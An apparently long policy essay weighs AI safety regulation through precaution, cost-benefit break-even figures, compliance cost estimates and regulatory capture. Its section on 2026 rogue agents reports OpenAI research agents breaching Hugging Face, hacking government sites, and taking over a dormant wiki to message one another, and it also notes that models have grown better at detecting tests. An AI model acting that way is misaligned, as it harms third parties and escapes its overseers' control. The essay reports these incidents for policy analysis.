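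Even people who agree to be cautious can disagree about what caution requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and a chemical might save it but would harm the animals that drink there. Hansson scores the lake's death at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. Under maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, the lake should be left alone, because the worst result is −12 without the chemical and −17 with it. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each choice with the one that would have been best in hindsight. Leaving the lake alone could turn out 7 points worse than treating it, while treating it could turn out only 5 points worse than leaving it alone, so this rule favors treatment. A government deciding whether to hold back a model that could defend computer networks faces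 much the same choice.

### Resilience and permissionless innovation

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered an alternative to precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and to learn from them. Anticipation requires spending money on dangers that experts have guessed at, and many of the guesses turn out wrong. Resilience draws on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity, which also help against dangers that nobody predicted. Wildavsky thought that a society that allowed no trials without a guarantee against error would give up its main way of finding out what is safe. Applied to AI, his argument might support public spending on vaccine factories and network security, which also protect people from natural epidemics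 and human hackers.

Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can tell what caused it. Wildavsky accepted anticipation for dangers that people could predict well and knew how to prevent. An AI catastrophe fits his theory poorly because it is hard to predict but might be too large to learn from. Some safety rules also serve resilience, such as a requirement that companies report accidents so that others can learn from them.

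Adam Thierer's principle of permissionless innovation reverses the Wingspread rule on the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to stop an innovator must make a compelling case that the innovation will cause serious harm. Thierer argues that policies designed around worst-case scenarios prevent the best outcomes. His favorite example is the American internet of the 1990s, when the government mostly let companies experiment and left problems to courts, consumer protection law and competition. He makes an exception for threats of tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm, so his dispute with safety advocates is partly about whether AI in fact poses such a threat. They fear that harm from AI could be catastrophic and irreversible, but they have more trouble showing that it is immediate. The internet is a less convincing precedent to them than to him because few of its early mistakes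 were irreversible.

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can easily change a technology when it is new, but can't yet foresee what will need changing. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. People who want early rules tend to cite the difficulty of changing a technology later, while people who want to wait cite the difficulty of foreseeing its harms. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to monitor and reverse. For AI, that favors duties that a regulator can readily adjust, and it counts against publishing the weights of a powerful model before anyone has tested it.

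### A break-even calculation

Sunstein's *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005) argues for replacing the precautionary principle with a comparison of costs and benefits. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an AI safety rule costs $10 billion a year and aims to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $5 trillion. US transport regulators value a prevented death at roughly $13 million, so $5 trillion is equivalent to about 385,000 deaths.

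The rule's expected yearly benefit is the reduction in the yearly chance of catastrophe multiplied by the loss. It breaks even when that benefit equals its cost:

reduction × $5 trillion = $10 billion

reduction = $10 billion ÷ $5 trillion = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

A rule that cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would break even. If the chance were only 0.1%, even a rule that eliminated it would fail the test, because it would remove 0.1 percentage points and breaking even takes 0.2. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes.

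| Assumption | Yearly cost | Loss from catastrophe | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10 billion | $5 trillion | 0.2 points |
| Society never recovers, so the loss is ten times larger | $10 billion | $50 trillion | 0.02 points |
| The rule also costs the public $40 billion a year in delayed products | $50 billion | $5 trillion | 1 point |
| The rule also prevents $4 billion a year in smaller accidents | $6 billion net | $5 trillion | 0.12 points |

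If a harm is irreversible, governments have some reason to act early, apart from the size of the loss. A legislature can repeal a bad rule later, but nobody can recall a published model or bring back people who have died. That reason is weaker if the rule is also hard to undo, for instance because an agency and a compliance industry have grown up around it.

The case for a rule can depend mostly on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose one group of experts puts the yearly chance of serious harm at 0.01% and another puts it at 2%, and that the rule would cut that chance by a fifth. The rule is then worth $100 million a year on the first estimate and $20 billion on the second. Giving the estimates equal weight yields $10.05 billion, just enough to justify the rule, but almost all of that comes from the higher estimate. A legislator who gave that estimate slightly less weight would conclude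 that the rule isn't justified. This is a reason to pay for better estimates, which testing and reporting rules could help to produce.

Forgone benefits are a reason against the rule, and an official who counts only what developers spend on lawyers and auditors will miss them. They are hard to measure because nobody can observe the products that companies never built. Separating them from compliance costs matters because a disclosure rule that costs developers little can still delay something valuable.

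### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to putting any probability into this calculation. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. New methods may appear quickly, but companies have to turn them into products, and organizations have to change how they work to use them. In fields such as medicine, safety requirements slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this delay to leave time to notice and fix problems. They also think people can control very capable systems with ordinary engineering tools, such as monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes, without first guaranteeing that a system has the right goals.

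In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals at odds with its makers' and causes a disaster, a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, though further research might settle it. They don't dismiss the risk, and they recommend resilience and measures that would be worthwhile whoever turned out to be right, including better reporting of accidents. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

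Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence much sooner, replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025). They pointed out that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adapt. More importantly, they argued that an AI company can use its own models to build better ones without selling anything to a hospital or a bank, so slow adoption elsewhere would not hold it back. METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic makes this argument stronger than it was in 2025. They also doubted that ordinary controls would contain a system smarter than the people watching it.

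The two camps still disagree widely about timing, but less about what to do now. In November 2025, members of both wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* that endorsed transparency, auditing and reporting. A person can therefore think superintelligence is decades away and still support several of the rules now before legislatures.

### Who gathers the evidence?

Opponents of safety rules often ask for "evidence-based" policy. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the scholarly case for it in *Science* in 2025, but they didn't argue that governments should wait. They wanted policy to help produce evidence as well as be shaped by it. Their proposals included encouraging developers to test models before release, requiring more disclosure about safety, monitoring harm after release and legally protecting outside researchers who probe models for faults.

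Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell were more suspicious of the slogan. In "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025), they recalled how tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for more proof to delay regulation. They argued that the available evidence on AI is biased, because companies decide what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. Governments that demanded strong evidence would therefore neglect new dangers. They proposed that governments begin with rules that uncover information, and listed 15 goals for such rules.

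The tobacco comparison is imperfect. When cigarette companies were spreading doubt about the harms of smoking, researchers had already linked it to cancer in large numbers of patients, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. But Casper and colleagues' point about disclosure doesn't depend on the comparison. If only the company has the evidence, legislators who wait for evidence before acting depend on the company to disclose it.

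The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, called the same difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that prove useless or harmful, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The report also found that models had become better at detecting when they were being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. The experts disagreed about the likelihood of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own.

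### The rogue agents of 2026

Later that year, AI agents began to cause problems outside the company that developed them. OpenAI said in July that its models were behind a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the main culprit was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI first treated the breach as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". It called the breach the most severe activity of its kind that it had found.

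In September the public learned of an earlier episode, in which OpenAI agents took over a dormant German software wiki in May and used it as a message board for one another (Irwin 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Outside researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names on a site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. OpenAI, which had known about the episode for weeks, admitted that it had not disclosed it and promised a framework for reporting such behavior.

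OpenAI later reported that its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no sign that they had reached private data at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in new model*, also report that the research lab Transluce traced a failed, rudimentary attempt to hack an Education Department site to agents that appeared to be OpenAI's. Transluce found suspicious activity on other government sites but could not always attribute it to the company. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reported undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico, and signs that some agents were still active in September.

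By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). OpenAI says a notice doesn't necessarily mean a security incident took place.

People drew different lessons from the Hugging Face breach. Irwin quotes Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the breach for METR, as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor and a host of the "All-In" podcast, called the alarm "another Covid hoax". OpenAI confirmed that the breach happened and published its findings. Cotra's figure can only be a judgment, because nobody knows how much harder the remaining steps would be.

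The incidents refute one version of the claim that the danger is speculative. AI agents have acted against their developer's wishes on other people's computers, at length and on a large scale, without any customer asking them to. Whether such behavior could lead to mass death remains speculative. The published accounts describe no deaths and nothing close to the $1 billion in damage that California's law would count as a catastrophe. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that models carry out complex cyberattacks most readily when developers have removed the usual safeguards, so the breach may be weaker evidence about the products ordinary customers use.

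In the break-even example, suppose that ten comparable incidents happened each year and that the $10 billion rule prevented all of them. The rule would pay for itself if each incident had at least a 1 in 5,000 chance of growing into the $5 trillion catastrophe, since ten such chances add up to the break-even probability of 0.2%. If the rule prevented only half of the incidents, the chance for each would have to be at least 1 in 2,500. Investigators can now count the incidents, but they can still only guess how likely one is to escalate.

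The incidents also complicate the argument about what governments should regulate, because the harm happened during development. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's review concerned its agents' use of the internet "during training and evaluation". A rule that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late, as would the penalties for harmful use that Andreessen Horowitz prefers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to leave time to correct mistakes, but slow adoption offers little protection from a model that its developer has never put on sale.

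Supporters of resilience can point out that Hugging Face survived and worked with OpenAI to repair the damage. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Axios that safety would come from open collaboration and "broad access to AI for every defender". But defenders can learn only from attacks they hear about, and outsiders, not OpenAI, brought the wiki episode to light. Michael Kratsios has suggested that worried companies can simply stop, but they too need to know what has happened, and OpenAI was still searching its records months later to find out what its agents had done. Under California law, the company could probably have kept quiet about a similar episode, because the duty to report mostly depends on actual harm.

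## Do safety rules slow innovation, and what do they cost?

The break-even example used an invented cost of $10 billion a year. Published estimates for real AI laws range from about €1 million per model to €31 billion over five years for a single statute. Much of the gap comes from how many companies each law covers, and some from a misreading. AI safety rules are too new to have much of a record, so both sides also cite evidence from older regulation. Opponents rely heavily on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

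### Europe's privacy law

The GDPR restricts what companies may do with personal data, and authorities can fine violators up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere, before and after the law took effect, so that a worldwide slump would not be mistaken for an effect of the law. According to a press release on PR Newswire, the main results were 26.1% fewer EU deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal. The later journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports the largest losses among new ventures, data-related ventures and those selling to consumers. A follow-up by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic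 Venture Investment?*, found that American investors also became less likely to lead European deals or finance them alone.

Comparing European with American investment may overstate the GDPR's damage. If an investor moved money from Europe to the United States because of the law, the European total fell and the American total rose, and both changes add to the measured European loss. The original study also covers only the law's early effects. Wagman had financial support from Data Catalyst, a group that promoted the findings, though that is no reason to reject the method.

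Another well-known study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell almost as steeply, so some of the missing apps would have been successful. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps. Some of the researchers had funding from the German state of Baden-Württemberg.

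Researchers objected in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022) that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the same time. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day, well before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which serves Europeans under the same law, had no comparable drop. This evidence seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps, but it does less to undermine the original study's survey of 650 German developers. In that survey, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

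Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from 12 months before the GDPR took effect to six months after. The sites cut back on outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. Google lost less business than its smaller rivals and gained market share. This fits the wider concern that large firms absorb fixed compliance costs more easily.

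These studies are reasonable evidence that a broad law can discourage new products, but much weaker evidence about the effects of frontier laws. The GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, and it reduced many firms' advertising income as well as adding paperwork. California's frontier law doesn't interfere with a developer's business model, and its main duties apply only to large developers, not to the young ventures that Jia and colleagues found were most affected by the GDPR. The GDPR is a better guide to the possible effects of a law that put duties on every company that uses AI to screen job applicants or set insurance prices.

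### Firms that stop at 49 employees

In France, a company takes on extra labor-law duties when it reaches 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to test whether firms hold back to avoid regulation. The share of firms that innovated fell among those just below the threshold. These firms also innovated less than others in response to a rise in demand, presumably because growth would have taken them to 50 employees.

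Aghion and colleagues fitted a model to the French data and estimated that the duties reduced innovation across the economy by 5.4%, with the whole loss in incremental improvements. Radical innovation was probably unaffected because, according to a Cato Institute research brief, a firm that decides to cross the threshold wants a success big enough to carry it well past 50 employees.

California's frontier law creates a similar threshold at $500 million in revenue. If crossing it cost a developer $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of its revenue, which would hardly persuade a fast-growing company to stay small. A French manufacturer with 49 workers faces a much larger burden for its size if it hires one more. The finding is more relevant to laws whose duties begin at a few dozen employees, or to a frontier law whose requirements cost tens of millions of dollars.

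### Can strict rules encourage innovation?

Harvard economist Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules push firms to find better methods, and that the savings can exceed the cost of compliance. Later research supports only part of this "Porter hypothesis". In a 2011 study of survey responses from about 4,200 factories in seven industrial countries, Paul Lanoie and colleagues found that stricter environmental policy was associated with more environmental research, but the gains from that research did not cover the cost of the rules. An AI testing rule might similarly lead to better tests without raising AI developers' profits.

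Medicines provide the best-known evidence against strict approval rules. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell from about 41 to 16. The number also fell in Britain, which had no such law at the time, so the American rule can't explain the whole decline. But it fell more sharply in the United States, and patients lost some useful drugs or got them late.

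A 2017 study by Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek US approval for a new kind of medical device waited about seven months (34%) longer than the next company. Technical novelty explained little of the difference. Waiting times fell when the regulator published objective guidelines, which suggests that much of the delay came from officials and companies not knowing what counted as proof. AI regulators would face the same difficulty, since there is no agreed way to prove a general-purpose model safe. This is a stronger argument against requiring approval before release than against requiring published safety plans, which don't make companies wait for a decision.

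People who think safety rules help an industry grow often cite aviation. In the 1920s, American aircraft makers and airlines asked for federal safety rules because fear of crashes kept passengers away, and Congress responded with the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Flying later became very safe and very common. Regulators deserve some of the credit, but so do better engines, radar and navigation, and we can't know how the industry would have developed without the rules. Aviation authorities could also learn from frequent crashes with clear causes, while AI regulators hope to avoid such accidents entirely.

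### Where the €31 billion came from

The most widely repeated cost estimate for an AI law began with a study that the European Commission paid for. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated the cost of the AI Act, then still a proposal. They worked for the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. Their starting point was a typical AI product that costs €170,000 to develop. If it counted as "high-risk" (because it helps decide who gets a job or a university place, for instance), the proposed requirements would cost:

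| Requirement | Cost per product |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of €170,000. But Renda and colleagues assumed that only 10% of AI products would be high-risk. They also subtracted about 36% for 2025, because companies would do some of this work without a law and would get better at the rest. They expected the Act to cost the EU economy about €1.5 billion in 2025, including certification.

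Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, gave a far larger figure in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. He also said that a typical small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose donors include large technology companies. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by all AI investment, high-risk or not, and left out the deduction for what companies already do. Renda and colleagues' yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €4.4 billion, a seventh of Mueller's total.

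CEPS was less convincing about the €400,000 figure. It said Mueller had probably reached it by adding up separate costs for a quality management system, a company's formal procedures for checking its own work. But Renda and colleagues themselves gave a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company of 100 people setting up such a system and certifying one product. Mueller took the top of that range, which applies to a company with no system in place, and presented it as the cost for a "typical" business. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), he defended including the quality system, while Commission staff replied that most AI makers already had one. That is probably truer of medical device companies than of software startups.

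The official study also has gaps, most of which lower its cost estimate. Renda and colleagues left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, as well as the cost of delayed entry to the market, which they called a "major opportunity cost". Their assumption that 10% of products would be high-risk was also a guess. If the share were twice as large, the total cost would roughly double.

The disputed figures remained in use after the rebuttal. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both repeat the 17% and the €400,000 as upper estimates. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* repeats the total in its title and puts the initial cost for a 50-person firm at €320,000 to €600,000, compared with Renda and colleagues' range of €216,000 to €319,000. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE has put the Act's cost to companies at about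 €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. That equals Renda and colleagues' upper estimate of global compliance costs in 2025, excluding certification.

All of these are forecasts, and nobody has yet published a good measurement of the cost of complying with the AI Act. The EU postponed the high-risk duties, so most companies have not had to meet them. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed simplifying the Act, projected savings of €297 million to €433 million. The Commission also admitted that late technical standards and missing guidance could raise costs significantly. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a policy brief from October 2025, describes high-risk developers struggling to get the information they need for compliance, especially when they build on open-source models. Such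 reports make a good case for clearer rules, but they don't measure how much compliance costs.

### What frontier laws cost

A law that covers only frontier models applies to far fewer companies, so its total cost should be much smaller. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), from The Future Society, a nonprofit that favors regulation, estimates the cost of an early and strict version of the EU's duties on general-purpose models. It assumes five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months per model, two rounds of outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documents and quality management. The estimated cost is about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build it, and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26 operations, or 0.07% of the investment.

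Those percentages make compliance look less expensive because the investment includes buying all the chips, which a company keeps using afterward. For GPT-4, the group counted €457 million of investment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate of $41 million for the training run alone. Measured against that estimate, compliance would have cost between 2% and 3%, which is still small but more than ten times the reported 0.22%.

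Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is a critic of New York's RAISE Act. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several AI chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $500 an hour, a high rate, the top first-year estimate comes to $1.4 million, close to The Future Society's figure for the largest models. Chatbot guesses are weak evidence, as is a rough calculation by a group campaigning for stricter rules, but it is notable that a critic and a supporter reached such similar figures.

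Rinehart also estimated costs for a stricter bill than New York's current law, whose amendments Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes. That bill required regular outside audits, which California does not. His figure is therefore probably a high estimate of the cost of complying with either state's current law. However, Illinois's audits will add costs from 2028, and complying with several states' differing laws costs more than complying with one.

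Under President Biden, the federal government proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculated that this came to 333 hours per company. Three trade groups, including TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce, said the department's estimate was much too low.

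Rinehart's article also shows how quickly costs grow when a law covers ordinary businesses. California commissioned economists to assess draft privacy rules that would apply to as many as 52,326 companies. They put the first-year cost at $835 million for the rules on automated decisions and $207 million for risk assessments. The cost of the automated-decision rules is high because they cover so many businesses, each of which would spend only about $22,000 to $33,000. If 15 frontier developers each spent $1.4 million, the total would be $21 million, about a fiftieth of the combined cost of the California rules.

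Rinehart used the state's figures to estimate that the automated-decision rules would cost $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years. Those figures seem to give a much lower total. A first year at $835 million followed by nine years at the state's highest estimate of $250 million a year comes to about $3.1 billion.

| Estimate | Who paid for or published it | Who must comply | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
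| Renda and colleagues | European Commission | Makers of high-risk AI in the EU | €1.5 billion in 2025 |
| Mueller | Center for Data Innovation | In effect, everyone investing in AI in the EU | €31 billion over five years |
| Draft California privacy rules | State of California | Up to 52,326 businesses | $1.04 billion in the first year |
| The Future Society | Published it itself | Developers of the largest models | €0.8–1.4 million per model |
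| Federal reporting rule | US Commerce Department | Up to 15 developers | 5,000 hours a year in total |
| Rinehart on New York's bill | American Enterprise Institute | Frontier developers | 1,070–2,810 hours each in the first year |

Frontier developers can easily afford sums like these. Dario Amodei predicted in 2024 that the models then in training would cost about $1 billion each, and the next generation closer to $10 billion. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. Compliance at $1.5 million would be 0.15% of the cost of a $1 billion training run, or 1.5% if the true compliance cost were ten times higher. Part of the compliance spending isn't new, since the main developers already test their models and publish safety policies.

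Delaying a model's release could cost far more than compliance paperwork. If a new model would bring in $5 billion a year, holding it back for a month would postpone about $400 million in revenue, well over 200 times the compliance bill, and users would lose a month of the model's benefits. California and New York don't require such a delay, but a licensing law might. In Europe, Meta held back its AI assistant for most of a year after privacy regulators objected, and Apple delayed its AI features, citing EU competition law. Neither company was responding to an AI safety rule, but both cases show that a firm will delay a product in a large market when it is unsure what the law allows.

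*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, argues that most of AI's economic benefit will come from using it rather than developing it. If so, narrow duties on a few developers should do little harm to growth, while a burden on every hospital or bank that uses AI could do a lot. The argument works for disclosure rules but less well for a rule that can keep a model off the market, because such a rule also delays every hospital and bank that would have used the model.

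### Lost trust, accidents and backlash

Supporters of regulation say that having no rules also has drawbacks. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) argues that firm requirements would give citizens the confidence to adopt AI. Even DIGITALEUROPE (2023), which worried about the burden on small software firms, said the AI Act could help AI spread in Europe "if done right".

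A hospital choosing between two AI systems usually can't tell which developer tested more carefully. If buyers can't recognize care, they won't pay extra for it, and a company that spends more on safety may lose business to one that doesn't. A credible outside standard would let buyers tell the two companies apart. Opponents of regulation reply that companies can earn trust through reputation, contracts and insurance. These do little for people who never chose to deal with the company, such as the owners of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over.

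Surveys only partly support the trust argument. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting firm that sells advice on AI governance, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% thought regulation was necessary, but 66% already used AI regularly. Distrust evidently does not stop most people from trying a chatbot, though it may matter more when AI is used to read their X-rays. A safety framework on a developer's website also seems unlikely to reassure many patients, so the trust argument favors independent checks more than disclosure alone.

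Accidents can destroy a business as well as hurt people. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had struck her. California suspended Cruise's permits, accusing the company of withholding information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept its permits and expanded. Supporters of regulation can point out that the permit system let the state stop one company without shutting down the industry, though opponents can answer that the permits didn't prevent the accident.

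A disaster may also lead to harsher rules than an industry would otherwise have faced. The drug law that Peltzman criticized had stalled in Congress until 1962, when news spread that thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress then passed the law, even though Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had protected most American families by using an older, weaker safety law to keep the drug off the market.

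## Do safety rules favour the largest AI companies?

Frontier developers can easily afford the compliance costs in the published estimates, which makes some opponents of regulation suspicious. A large company may want a safety rule for reasons that have little to do with safety if the rule costs it almost nothing but costs a startup a great deal. David Sacks, Marc Andreessen and others accuse the leading AI companies, above all Anthropic, of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

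### Capture, rivals' costs and bootleggers

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can do things for a company that the company can't do for itself, such as keeping new competitors out. A few large firms each have a lot to gain from such a favor, so they organize to get it. Each consumer loses too little to bother fighting back. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business. The columnist Erick Erickson, who applies the theory to AI in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), notes that the board never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. (Erickson also says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column.)

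An industry can capture its regulator without bribery, because officials who know little about a technical subject have to ask people who know more, and those people often work for the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Ball adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies might also try to influence a central AI regulator, to seek protection from AI itself.

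Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983) how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs its competitors more, they have to charge more or sell less, and the company can raise its own prices or take their customers. It gains overall if the extra profit exceeds its own cost of complying. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal producer accused larger ones of agreeing with the miners' union to impose high wages across the industry. The larger producers used more machinery and fewer workers per ton, so high wages raised their costs less.

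Bruce Yandle, another economist, gave the theory its best-known illustration in 1983. Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. He warned that the bootleggers usually win, and that in AI they would become a cartel protected by the government from startups and open-source competition.

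We can't tell from Yandle's story whether the ban is a good idea, since Sunday closing might reduce drunkenness even if every bootlegger in the county profits from it. But the story suggests looking closely at the form of a rule, because a bootlegger wants a ban on selling liquor but not on drinking it.

### A rule that costs $5 million

If a safety rule cost every developer $5 million a year, a firm with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of that revenue on compliance, which could wipe out its profit. A firm with $50 billion would spend 0.01%, and might consider that worthwhile if the rule drove the smaller firm out of business. Erickson makes this argument about audits and prefers product liability, because its cost grows with what a product does. But liability can favor large firms too, since a court judgment that Google could pay might bankrupt a startup.

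Now suppose the rule exempts firms with revenue of $500 million or less, roughly as California does for its heaviest duties.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0 |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The exemption removes the 10% burden, and with it most of the case that the rule would crush startups. But the $600 million firm still pays a share of its revenue 83 times larger than the giant's, and it now competes with a $400 million firm that pays nothing. Exempt firms may also face some indirect costs, for instance if a bank won't buy a model without the audit that larger suppliers provide. These disadvantages are real, but a cost below 1% of revenue is unlikely to decide which firms survive in a fast-growing industry. Published estimates for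 the California and New York laws are also closer to $1.4 million than to $5 million.

The exemption matters so much that an accusation of regulatory capture has to be about a particular rule. A company that supports California's law is asking for something quite different from one that wants every developer to be licensed.

### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. Sacks, then the White House AI czar, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging startups. A week later Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic had no reason to hurt startups, because they were among its most important customers. He added that the California law it had endorsed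 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

Amodei's argument about that law was stronger than Sacks's. But Sacks was complaining about state regulation in general, and a startup that sells hiring software may have to comply with broader state laws that Anthropic's example doesn't cover.

The accusation is harder to apply to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that AI company employees published on July 28, 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, not to slow it immediately. Many employees of large AI companies own shares in them, so they could profit from rules that kept competitors out. But *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports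 that the signers also included staff at smaller venture-backed labs such as Thinking Machines, who would have the most to fear from such rules.

### The September call for a slowdown

The companies' leaders went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek wider agreements with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

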